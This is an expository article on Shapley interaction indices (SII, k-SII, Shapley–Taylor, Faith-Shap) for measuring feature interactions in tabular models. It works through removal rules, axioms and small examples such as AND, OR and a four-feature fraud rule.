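# Whether Shapley interaction indices reliably detect higher-order feature interactions in tabular models

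## Feature interactions and how a model becomes a game

Shapley interaction indices measure how strongly two or more inputs of a prediction model act together. They extend the Shapley value from single inputs to pairs and larger groups. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. People use the indices mostly on tabular models, which predict one column of a table from the others, called features. Usually the model predicts well and someone wants to know which features it combines. A lender may wonder whether debt matters more for borrowers with unstable incomes, and a geneticist may look for genes that raise disease risk only in combination.

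Before using an index to measure whether features act together, the analyst has to define "act together" precisely and decide how to run the model with some of its features missing. Both choices change the result, sometimes even its sign.

Most tabular models belong to one of two families. The first, gradient-boosted trees, sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to a row of the table, such as whether income is below 30,000, and outputs a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. An interaction can enter when a single path through a tree tests two features, because the second test matters only for rows that passed the first.

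A feedforward neural network passes the features through layers of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Interactions arise at the hidden units, where the nonlinear function acts on several features at once.

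Neither boosted trees nor neural networks are clearly more accurate. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the best models of each kind on 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees won on 31.6% of them, conventionally trained networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on 34.5%. Newer pretrained networks do better still on some tests. On 13 regression datasets, *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) ranks two of them, EXAONE-Tabular and TabPFN-3, above a heavily tuned version of AutoGluon, which automates the choice and tuning of models. Questions about feature interactions come up for all of these models.

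### Interaction as non-additivity

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* has a simple example, a model that prices houses from size and location. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000. A good location adds 50,000 and a large size adds 100,000. If the model prices a large house in a good location at 300,000, the two effects simply add up and there is no interaction. If the price is 400,000, the combination contributes 100,000 that neither feature contributes alone:

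400,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 100,000

The general definition covers any number of features. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, call a set of features an interaction of a function f if nobody can write f as a sum of functions, one for each feature in the set, such that each function leaves its own feature out. For the pair x₁ and x₂, no interaction means that

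f(x) = g(all features except x₁) + h(all features except x₂)

The product x₁x₂ can't be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so the two features interact. For positive inputs, log(x₁x₂) can, since it equals log x₁ + log x₂. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use it as their example of an additive relation in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*. For smooth functions, a quick check is to differentiate f once by x₁ and once by x₂. Friedman and Popescu (2008) build this check into their definition of interaction in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. The result is 1 for the product, which indicates an interaction, and 0 for the logarithm, which indicates none.

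An interaction's order is the number of features it contains, and "higher-order" means three or more. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), an example from Tsang and colleagues, the pair {1, 2} and the triple {2, 3, 4} are interactions. Any subset of an interaction is an interaction if it has at least two features, so the pairs {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} are interactions too.

This definition is too strict to be much use as a yes-or-no test on a fitted network. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) points out that even a single hidden unit computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) creates an interaction. With inputs of 1 or −1, the unit's four corner values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which give a nonzero result, 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. In a trained network nearly all weights differ from zero, so nearly all features meet in some hidden unit and interact to some tiny degree. In practice, we therefore need a number for how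 strong each interaction is.

### The output scale

Any interaction value depends on the scale of the model's output. For example, a logistic model might start from a base value of −4 in log-odds, add 2 for each of two yes-or-no features that is "yes", and convert the total into a probability.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| one of the two | −2 | 0.119 |
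| both | 0 | 0.500 |

In log-odds, the interaction is 0 − (−2) − (−2) + (−4) = 0. For the same model and inputs, the interaction in probability is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28, which is more than half of the highest probability in the table.

Features can also interact in log-odds but not in probability. Suppose the base probability is 0.1 and each of two features adds 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The interaction is then zero in probability but about −0.50 in log-odds.

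Medical statisticians have long known that interactions depend on the scale used to measure effects. Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity of effects*, explain that an interaction in a linear model of probabilities is a departure from adding effects, while an interaction in a logistic model is a departure from multiplying them. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) shows that a treatment that shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount can therefore change different patients' risk by different amounts. Neither scale is correct in general. Boosted-tree classifiers usually sum their trees in log-odds and convert the total to a probability, so an analyst can explain the same classifier on either scale, and readers need to know which one was used to interpret a list of its interactions.

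### From a prediction to a game

A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function v, where v(S) is the payoff that a subset S of the players can obtain. To explain a model, the analyst treats the features as the players. A coalition S is a subset of features whose values are treated as known while the others are treated as missing, and v(S) is the model's output in that case. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ coalitions, a little over a million.

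Most models cannot run with features missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 explanation methods and found that each one needs a rule for simulating feature removal. Three rules matter most here. Write x for the row under explanation, x_S for its known values, R for the removed features and X for a random row of the data.

- Baseline removal replaces each removed feature with a fixed reference value b, such as zero or the column's average: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R).
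- Marginal removal, also known as interventional removal, replaces the removed features with draws from the data that ignore the known values, and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
- Conditional removal averages only over values that are plausible given the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a loan applicant is 19 years old and the analyst removes the feature "years in work". The baseline rule might substitute the average, say 15 years. The marginal rule draws a value from all applicants, so it sometimes gives the model a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The conditional rule draws only from applicants aged about 19, which produces realistic values but requires estimating how the features depend on one another.

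All three removal methods give the model's actual prediction when every feature is known. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that marginal and conditional removal give the same results when the features are independent. When features are dependent, one method can show an interaction between a pair of features where the other shows none.

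The payoff need not be a prediction. A game built on a prediction has one value function per row, in the units of the output, and describes why the model gave this applicant this score. A game built on predictive power has one value function for a whole dataset. There v(S) measures how well the model predicts the true outcomes Y when only S is known, for example as the negative of its average error:

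v(S) = −E[loss(F_S(X), Y)]

where F_S is the model after one of the removal rules has taken out everything except S. This game needs the true outcomes, which the prediction game does not. Some methods go further and train a separate model for every coalition, and what they then measure is the information in the features more than the behavior of any one model.

### The Shapley value, the discrete derivative and the Möbius coefficient

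Once there is a game, the Shapley value divides its total payoff among single features. For feature i among n features it is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. In words: let the features join one at a time, record how much the payoff changes when i joins, and average over all possible orders. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions together. The shares add up to v(all) − v(none), features with identical contributions get identical shares, a feature that never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

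The discrete derivative measures interaction directly. For a pair i and j, next to a coalition S of other features, it is

Δ(i, j; S) = v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S)

which is the house-price calculation again. Larger groups use the same alternating sum over all their subsets, with a plus sign for the full group, a minus sign for every subset one smaller, and so on.

The Möbius coefficient m(S), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend, is the discrete derivative of the group S when all other features are absent. It is the part of the payoff that belongs to S itself and to none of its smaller subsets. The payoff v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S. Fumagalli and colleagues show that in a prediction game, these coefficients are also the terms of functional ANOVA, which statisticians use to split a function into main effects, pairwise terms and higher-order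 terms.

The logical AND of two yes-or-no features makes a good test case. The function returns 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The row to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). For marginal removal, the two features are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2.

| | Baseline removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 1/4 |
| v(1) and v(2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| v(1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
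| Shapley value of each feature | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Discrete derivative of the pair | 1 | 1/4 |
| Möbius coefficient of each single feature | 0 | 1/4 |
| Möbius coefficient of the pair | 1 | 1/4 |

With baseline removal, the whole payoff comes from the pair, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between the two features. With marginal removal, knowing one feature already raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, so part of the payoff is attributed to the single features. These figures also apply only to this row. For the same function at (1, 0), marginal removal gives the pair 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4.

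The Shapley value of a feature equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups that contain it, each divided by the size of its group. This is why interactions disappear from ordinary Shapley values. A value of 1/2 may be the feature's own effect or half of a pair's interaction effect, and we can't tell which from the value alone.

With two features, the discrete derivative and the Möbius coefficient of the pair are the same number, because there are no other features to be present or absent. With three features, they can differ. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ at the row (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the discrete derivative of {1, 2} is 1 when feature 3 is absent and 2 when it is present. For the plain product x₁x₂x₃, the Möbius coefficient of {1, 2} is 0, even though the two features interact by the definition of non-additivity. Interaction indices differ in how they combine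 such values into one number per group.

### Synergy, redundancy and substitution

Synergy means that features together contribute more than the sum of their individual contributions. The standard example is AND at (1, 1), where the discrete derivative is 1 under baseline removal.

If we replace AND with OR, the function returns 1 when at least one input is 1. The baseline values become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the discrete derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Either feature is enough, so the second adds nothing once the first is present. This substitution is a property of the function, so it is present even if the two features are unrelated in the data. The Shapley values are both 1/2, as they were for AND.

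Statistical redundancy is a property of the data. Suppose a table records the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and either column alone explains 60% of the variation in the outcome. Both together still explain 60%. If the game measures predictive power, with a separate model for each coalition, the discrete derivative is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6, even if the outcome is a linear function of temperature and the columns don't interact under the definition.

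So a negative value can come from substitution or from redundancy, and the sign can change with the choice of payoff. Suppose the payoff for the OR of two independent fair coins is instead the amount of the outcome's variance that the known features remove. One feature removes 1/16 and both remove 3/16, which gives a discrete derivative of +1/16. The two features substitute for each other in a single prediction but are synergistic in predictive power, because the second settles the outcome when the first is 0.

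Papers also define synergy and redundancy differently. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) use the covariance, across the data, between a pair's functional ANOVA term and the model's whole output. They call the interaction synergy if it is positive and redundancy if it is negative. With independent features this covariance is never negative, so their test classifies OR as synergy. The test is useful for separating overlap in the data from everything else, but it puts AND and OR in the same class.

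### The fitted model and the process behind the data

All of these quantities are defined for a function, which can be either the fitted model or the process that generated the data, meaning the true average outcome for each combination of feature values. A bank auditing its own credit model cares about the model, including its mistakes, while a geneticist uses a model only to learn about the process.

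A spurious interaction is one that appears in a fitted model or in an index's results but not in the data-generating process. Friedman and Popescu warned that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial spurious interactions when features are strongly correlated. If the outcome depends on x₁² and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, a model that learns x₁x₂ will predict almost as well as one that learns the square. An index that then detects an interaction between x₁ and x₂ describes the model correctly, even though the process has no such interaction.

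A model can also lack an interaction that exists in the process that generated the data. If every tree in a boosted ensemble makes only one split, each tree uses only one feature, so the ensemble is additive regardless of the data. With baseline or marginal removal, the correct interaction score for every pair of features is then zero on the scale where the tree outputs are summed.

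## How Shapley interaction indices are defined and where they disagree

Interaction indices average the discrete derivatives of a group of features over coalitions of the other features, and each index uses its own weights. Two indices can therefore give different strengths, and sometimes opposite signs, for the same pair of features in the same model and row.

In the formulas below, S is the group being scored, W is a coalition of other features, and Δ(S; W) is the discrete derivative of S when W is present. As before, m(T) is the Möbius coefficient of a group T, and n is the number of features. The order k of an explanation is the size of its largest groups, so an order-2 explanation has values for single features and pairs.

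### Why the Shapley conditions leave a choice

The four conditions behind the Shapley value extend easily to groups of features. Linearity, which covers sums of games, and symmetry, which covers interchangeable features, need no change. Under the dummy condition, a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount and has no interactions. Under efficiency, the values of all groups up to order k sum to v(all) − v(none), so adding v(none) gives the prediction.

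For single features these conditions leave exactly one solution, but for groups they leave many. Take a pure AND of t features, whose payoff is 1 when all t are present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero Möbius coefficient belongs to the full group. By symmetry, each single feature gets the same value a. At order 1, efficiency requires t·a = 1, so a must be 1/t. At order 2 each pair also gets a value b, and efficiency requires

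t·a + [t(t − 1)/2]·b = 1

This single equation has two unknowns, so any b is allowed as long as a is chosen to satisfy it. By linearity, the ambiguity extends to every other game, because every game is a sum of such ANDs weighted by their Möbius coefficients.

Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, based their theory of interaction on linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition. In their main theorem, as Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal restate it in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, linearity and the dummy condition force an index to be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, and symmetry makes the weights depend only on the sizes of the sets involved. These axioms don't determine the weights, so each index needs an additional condition to fix them.

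### The Shapley interaction index

The pairwise version of the Shapley interaction index, or SII, goes back to the game theorist Owen. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Its formula is

SII(S) = Σ [ |W|! (n − |W| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ(S; W)

where the sum runs over all coalitions W that contain no member of S. The weights have a simple reading. Draw a size for W at random, with every size from 0 to n − |S| equally likely, then draw a coalition of that size at random. SII is the discrete derivative one should expect. In the earlier example x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the discrete derivative of {1, 2} was 1 without feature 3 and 2 with it, so the SII of the pair is 1.5. For a single feature, SII is the Shapley value.

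The extra requirement is the recursive axiom, which defines the interaction between features i and j as the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i in a game where j is always absent. The same step extends the definition to larger groups, one feature at a time. Since the Shapley values of single features are already fixed, the axiom determines every interaction value.

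Researchers disagree about whether this is a good reason to prefer SII. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the recursive axiom is less natural than Shapley's own conditions and mainly serves to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues also call it "tailor-made", but they found a more intuitive replacement. It applies when the members of a group have no effect until all of them are present, so that the group behaves like one merged player, and it requires the group's interaction value to equal that player's Shapley value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to the recursive axiom when combined with linearity, symmetry and a group version of the dummy condition, which gives SII a better defense than the original axiom suggests.

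The index also has a short form in Möbius coefficients, which Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, prove:

SII(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

The Shapley interaction index of S adds up shares of the coefficients of S itself and every larger group T that contains it. The shares come from treating S as a single player and having all players arrive in random order. In an AND of the features in T, the discrete derivative of S is 1 if the other |T| − |S| members of T have already arrived, and 0 otherwise. The, merged player arrives after all of them with probability 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), which is the share for T. A pair therefore gets all of its own coefficient, half of the coefficient of each triple that contains it, a third for each group of four, and so on.

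SII does not satisfy efficiency, because its single-feature values already sum to v(all) − v(none) before the values for pairs and larger groups are added. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that for an AND of all n features, each pair gets 1/(n − 1), so the pairs alone total n/2. With ten features, the pairwise values sum to 5, although the function never exceeds 1.

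### SHAP interaction values and k-SII

One way to restore the sum is to keep the pairwise SII and correct the single features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, did this for tree models. Their SHAP interaction values form a square table with one row and one column per feature. Half of the pairwise SII goes into cell (i, j) and half into cell (j, i). The diagonal cell holds what remains of the feature's Shapley value φ(i):

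Φ(i, j) = SII(i, j) / 2

Φ(i, i) = φ(i) − Σ Φ(i, j), summed over all other features j

Each row sums to the feature's Shapley value, and the whole table sums to v(all) − v(none).

A small tree from the same paper predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the patients in each of the four combinations. This is the earlier two-feature AND under marginal removal, multiplied by 80. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom therefore has a Shapley value of 30, and the SII of the pair is 20. The table splits the SII equally between the two off-diagonal cells, with 10 in each, and has 20 in each diagonal cell. The four cells add up to 60, the difference between the prediction of 80 and the average risk of 20. An analyst who reads a single off-diagonal cell as the whole interaction gets half its value, which is an easy mistake to make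 when comparing results from different software.

The recursive axiom also helps with computation. Lundberg and colleagues run their fast algorithm for tree Shapley values once with feature j fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent, then take the difference.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the correction to any order. They call the result n-Shapley values; other authors call it k-SII. The values at order k build on those at order k − 1:

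- For groups of exactly k features, k-SII is the SII.
- For a smaller group S, add to its value at order k − 1 the sum of the SII of all groups of size k that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number B with index k − |S|.

The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence from number theory that begins B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0. They are the multipliers that keep the total equal to v(all) − v(none) at every order. At order 2, the rule subtracts half of each pairwise SII from both features in the pair, so it reproduces SHAP interaction values, except that each pair has one number instead of two halves. The correction needs no further runs of the model because k-SII follows directly from the SII values (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026, *TN-SHAP-G*).

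The drawback of k-SII is that a small group's value depends on the order the analyst chose. A pair's score at order 2 generally differs from its score at order 3, even for the same model and row.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues took a different route. They dropped the recursive axiom, required efficiency from the start, and added the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, an AND of the features in T contributes nothing to any smaller group inside T, unless that group has the top order k. The resulting index has two parts:

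- For |S| < k, the value is m(S), the discrete derivative with all other features absent.
- For |S| = k, the value is (k/n) · Σ Δ(S; W) / C(n − 1, |W|), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The Möbius coefficient of each group T with more than k features is divided evenly among T's subsets of size k. For k = 2, each pair in a triple receives a third of the triple's coefficient, and each pair in a four-way group receives a sixth of that group's coefficient.

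The Shapley-Taylor interaction index is named after the Taylor series, which approximates a function using its derivatives at one point, plus a remainder. In the index, the lower-order terms are derivatives at the empty coalition, and the top-order terms make up the remainder.

For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, the Shapley–Taylor index at order 2 gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, as most people would expect from the formula. SII gives each pair c/2. If the single features absorb the difference, as in SHAP interaction values, each gets 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its definition gives 1 − c/6.) These main effects are negative when c is above 6, even though each feature raises the output.

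The Shapley-Taylor index measures lower-order effects only at the empty coalition. At order 2, a single feature's value is its effect when all other features are missing, and any further effect it has when other features are present is assigned to the pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that the top-order terms mix interactions of that order with all higher ones, but answer that the mixing shrinks as the maximum order k grows, although the explanation also gets longer. Tsai and colleagues consider this way of dividing effects a serious flaw because it leaves too little information in the lower-order terms and assigns more to the top-order terms than they can represent.

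### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues started from another property of the Shapley value, that it solves a fitting problem. The problem is to approximate the payoff of every coalition by adding up one number for each feature present. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, explain that the Shapley values are the numbers that minimize the weighted squared error when the approximation must be exact for the empty and full coalitions.

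Faith-Shap extends the fit to groups. It assigns a number E(T) to every group of up to k features so as to minimize

Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ E(T) ]²

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S and the inner one over the groups T inside S with at most k features. The weights are the ones from the Shapley value's own fitting problem:

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

These weights become infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces an exact fit there and so guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that among all indices defined by such a fit, only this one meets all four Shapley conditions. Its solution in Möbius coefficients is

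E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · [ |S| / (k + |S|) ] · C(k, |S|) · Σ [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] · m(T)

where the sum runs over the groups T that contain S and have more than k members. At order 2, a group of t features passes 6/[t(t + 1)] of its coefficient to each of its pairs and −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] to each of its single features.

Individual Faith-Shap values lack a simple interpretation, because each is a regression coefficient chosen so that the whole set fits well. A value can therefore differ from any effect that one could observe by adding features to a coalition. Faith-Shap's uniqueness also requires the additional assumption that an index should be a best fit under some weighting. This assumption is arguably easier to accept than the recursive axiom.

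| Index | What fixes the weights | Sums to the prediction | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | Recursive axiom | No | Efficiency |
| SHAP interaction values | Pairwise SII, with main effects as the remainder | Yes | Groups of three or more |
| k-SII | SII with Bernoulli corrections | Yes | Scores that stay the same when k changes |
| Shapley–Taylor | Interaction distribution axiom | Yes | Lower orders that reflect the other features |
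| Faith-Shap | Best weighted fit | Yes | A direct reading of single values |

### A four-feature AND at order 2

Suppose a fraud model outputs 1 if a transaction is large, foreign, made at night and made from a new device, and 0 otherwise. The row to explain meets all four conditions, the baseline row meets none, and the analyst uses baseline removal. The payoff is then 1 for the full coalition and 0 for every other one. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient is the four-way one, which equals 1. An analyst who asks for an order-2 explanation gets these values:

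| | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six pairs | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/6 |
| Each of the four single features | −1/4 | −1/5 | 0 |
| Sum over pairs | 2 | 9/5 | 1 |
| Sum over single features | −1 | −4/5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

k-SII assigns each pair 1/(4 − 2 + 1) = 1/3. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4 and belongs to three pairs, so its corrected value is 1/4 − 3 · (1/2) · (1/3) = −1/4. For Faith-Shap, the shares above give 6/(4 · 5) = 3/10 for each pair and −2 · 2/(4 · 5) = −1/5 for each feature. Shapley–Taylor divides the single unit evenly among the six pairs, so each pair gets 1/6 and each feature gets 0.

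The pairwise values differ because the indices weight coalitions differently. The discrete derivative of a pair, say "large" and "foreign", is 0 unless both other features are present, and then it is 1. The pair's value is therefore just the weight that each index puts on that case:

| Other features present | SII and k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/2 |
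| One of the two | 1/3 | 4/10 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/6 |

SII treats all coalition sizes alike, Faith-Shap favors the middle, and Shapley–Taylor favors small coalitions. The same pattern holds for any number of features.

It also helps to add the values back up and see which payoffs they imply for each coalition.

| Features present | True payoff | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
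| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Faith-Shap's weights, the total squared error is 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for k-SII and 0.271 for Shapley–Taylor. Faith-Shap necessarily has the lowest error because it is defined to minimize this measure. k-SII comes close because, at order 2, it also solves a fitting problem, with slightly different weights (*shapiq*, 2024).

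None of the columns reproduces the function, because single and pairwise terms cannot express a four-way AND. The order-2 explanation shows six positive pairwise interactions of equal size, although the function has no pairwise term. By the non-additivity definition, the pairs do interact, as parts of the four-way interaction. But a reader who sees only this explanation could wrongly conclude that "large" and "foreign" together are enough to raise the output, when a large foreign transaction scores 0 unless the other two conditions also hold. The negative single-feature values under k-SII and Faith-Shap are just as easy to misread, since no feature in this function ever lowers the output.

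The indices also differ in how much false pairwise interaction they show, and the gap widens as more features interact. For an AND of ten features, each pair scores 0.111 under k-SII, 0.055 under Faith-Shap and 0.022 under Shapley–Taylor. A fixed threshold for a strong interaction would therefore mean something different for each index.

The removal rule also affects the indices. If the four conditions are independent, each holds for half of all transactions, and the analyst uses marginal removal, then all 15 groups have a Möbius coefficient of 1/16, so there is now a real pairwise term of 0.063. The indices are much closer together, at 0.146, 0.144 and 0.115, but more than 40% of each value still comes from larger groups.

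### Changing the order, and changing signs

Raising the order of the explanation changes the pairwise values again. For the fraud model with baseline removal, each pair gets:

| Order of the explanation | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/6 |
| 3 | −1/6 | −1/5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At order 3, k-SII gives each of the four triples 1/2, for a total of 2, and the pair values sum to −1. A reader who takes positive values as synergy and negative values as substitution would therefore draw opposite conclusions about the pairs from the order-2 and order-3 explanations of the same prediction. At order 4, all three indices correctly give 1 to the four-way group and 0 to everything else. The uncorrected SII of a pair stays at 1/3 throughout, because its formula does not involve k.

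Indices of the same order can also disagree on the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues built a game with 11 workers in which each worker contributes one unit and every pair loses 0.1 units to friction, except that a lone worker produces nothing. They argue that a sensible explanation should give each worker about 1 and each pair about −0.1. At order 2, Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, and SII gives 0.5 and 0.

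The pairwise SII is zero here because, when all players are alike, it depends only on what the first and last players to join contribute, and both contribute nothing. The first worker adds nothing because nobody can work alone, and the eleventh adds nothing because ten new sources of friction cancel one unit of work. Shapley–Taylor sets each single value to what a lone worker produces, which is 0, so it spreads the whole total of 5.5 over the 55 pairs, or 0.1 each.

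The example favors Faith-Shap, but the better index depends on what the analyst wants to know. For a lone worker, Faith-Shap implies a payoff of 0.95, when the true payoff is 0. Shapley–Taylor is exact for lone workers but wrong for almost all other coalitions. In a tabular model, a coalition of one feature is a row in which every other feature has its baseline or average value. An analyst interested in departures from a typical customer may want to weight those coalitions heavily, while one interested in the row with its actual values may not.

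Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against SII using a majority vote among three features, where the payoff is 1 when at least two are present. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so the SII of every pair is 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3. They find the zero misleading because the function is all about interaction. The same objection applies to the later Faith-Shap, which also gives the pairs 0 because its order-2 values always equal those of k-SII when there are three features. The zero is a correct average of two opposite effects, and Shapley–Taylor arrives at 1/3 by weighting the coalitions without the third feature more heavily.

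### When the indices agree

Most of these differences come from Möbius coefficients above the chosen order. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the indices that satisfy efficiency differ in how they distribute those coefficients to lower orders. If a game has no interactions above order k, there is nothing to distribute, so k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap at order k all equal the Möbius coefficients. This is the core of Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem that they recover additive models. SII agrees with them for groups of size k, but its values for smaller groups still include shares of the larger groups' coefficients.

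The indices also agree at order 1, where they all reduce to the Shapley value, and the three that satisfy efficiency agree at order n, where they equal the Möbius coefficients.

Analysts usually don't know in advance the highest order of interaction in a fitted model. A boosted ensemble whose trees test at most two features each has no interactions above order 2 on the scale where the tree outputs are summed, as long as the analyst uses baseline or marginal removal. Deeper trees may have higher-order interactions, and Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order. Computing two indices at the same order is a partial check. If k-SII and Shapley–Taylor disagree at order 2, the game must contain interactions among three or more features. Such interactions can also exist when the indices agree, because higher-order coefficients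 with opposite signs can cancel.

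## The case that the indices describe the fitted model exactly

Many users of these indices see no problem in the fact that different indices give different values. A mean and a median also differ, and both correctly describe the same list of numbers. On this view, an interaction value describes the fitted model. Once an analyst has chosen an index, an order and a removal rule, the value for every pair follows from the model's outputs. The axioms define what that value means, and for trees a program can compute it without sampling coalitions.

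Lundberg and colleagues defended Shapley values for tree models on these grounds. They wanted a property they call consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect on the output. Two common importance scores for trees lack it. Gain is the total error that a feature's splits remove in training, and split count is the number of those splits. Lundberg and colleagues take the earlier tree, in which only patients with both fever and cough have a risk of 80, and add 10 points for anyone with a cough. Cough now matters more than fever, but gain and split count both rank it lower. The Shapley value of cough rises from 30 to 35, while that of fever stays at 30. The SII of the pair stays at 20 because the extra 10 points depend on cough alone.

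Defenders can also answer the complaint that marginal removal feeds the model unrealistic rows, such as the 19-year-old with 30 years of work. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) notes that a trained model's behavior outside its training data can also be of interest to someone who only wants to explain that model.

### The recovery theorem

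A generalized additive model (GAM) of order k is a sum of functions that each use at most k features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the model is a GAM of order k, then k-SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap at order k give the same values, and these values are the terms of a GAM that adds up to the model. The theorem assumes that the value function uses marginal removal, or conditional removal with independent features.

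The three indices all equal the Möbius coefficients if the game has no interactions above order k, so the proof only has to show that every group of more than k features has a coefficient of zero.

Each term g of the GAM uses at most k features, so a group S with more than k features must contain some feature i that g does not use. The Möbius coefficient of S is an alternating sum of payoffs over the subsets of S, so we can pair each subset without i with the same subset plus i. The two payoffs in a pair enter the sum with opposite signs. Under marginal removal they are also equal, because fixing the value of i doesn't change the average of a function that ignores i. Each pair therefore cancels, and the coefficient of S is zero for g. It is also zero for the whole model, whose payoff is the sum of the payoffs of its terms.

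The function 2x₁ + x₂x₃ is a GAM of order 2. Suppose the row to explain is (1, 3, 2), the features have averages of 0, 1 and 1, and the product x₂x₃ averages 1.5 in the data because the two features are correlated. Marginal removal then gives:

| Group | Payoff v | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {1} | 3.5 | 2 |
| {2} | 3 | 1.5 |
| {3} | 2 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 0 |
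| {2, 3} | 6 | 2.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 8 | 0 |

The triple has a coefficient of zero, so there is no third-order effect for the indices to distribute. At order 2, all three indices assign 2, 1.5 and 0.5 to the single features, 2.5 to the pair {2, 3}, and 0 to the other pairs.

The pair's score differs from the product x₂x₃ = 3 · 2 = 6 because the same function can be written as a GAM in many ways, and the removal rule picks one of them. Here x₂ has an effect of its own even when x₃ is missing, because x₃ then averages 1. The theorem guarantees a correct decomposition of the model, but not necessarily the one the modeler wrote down.

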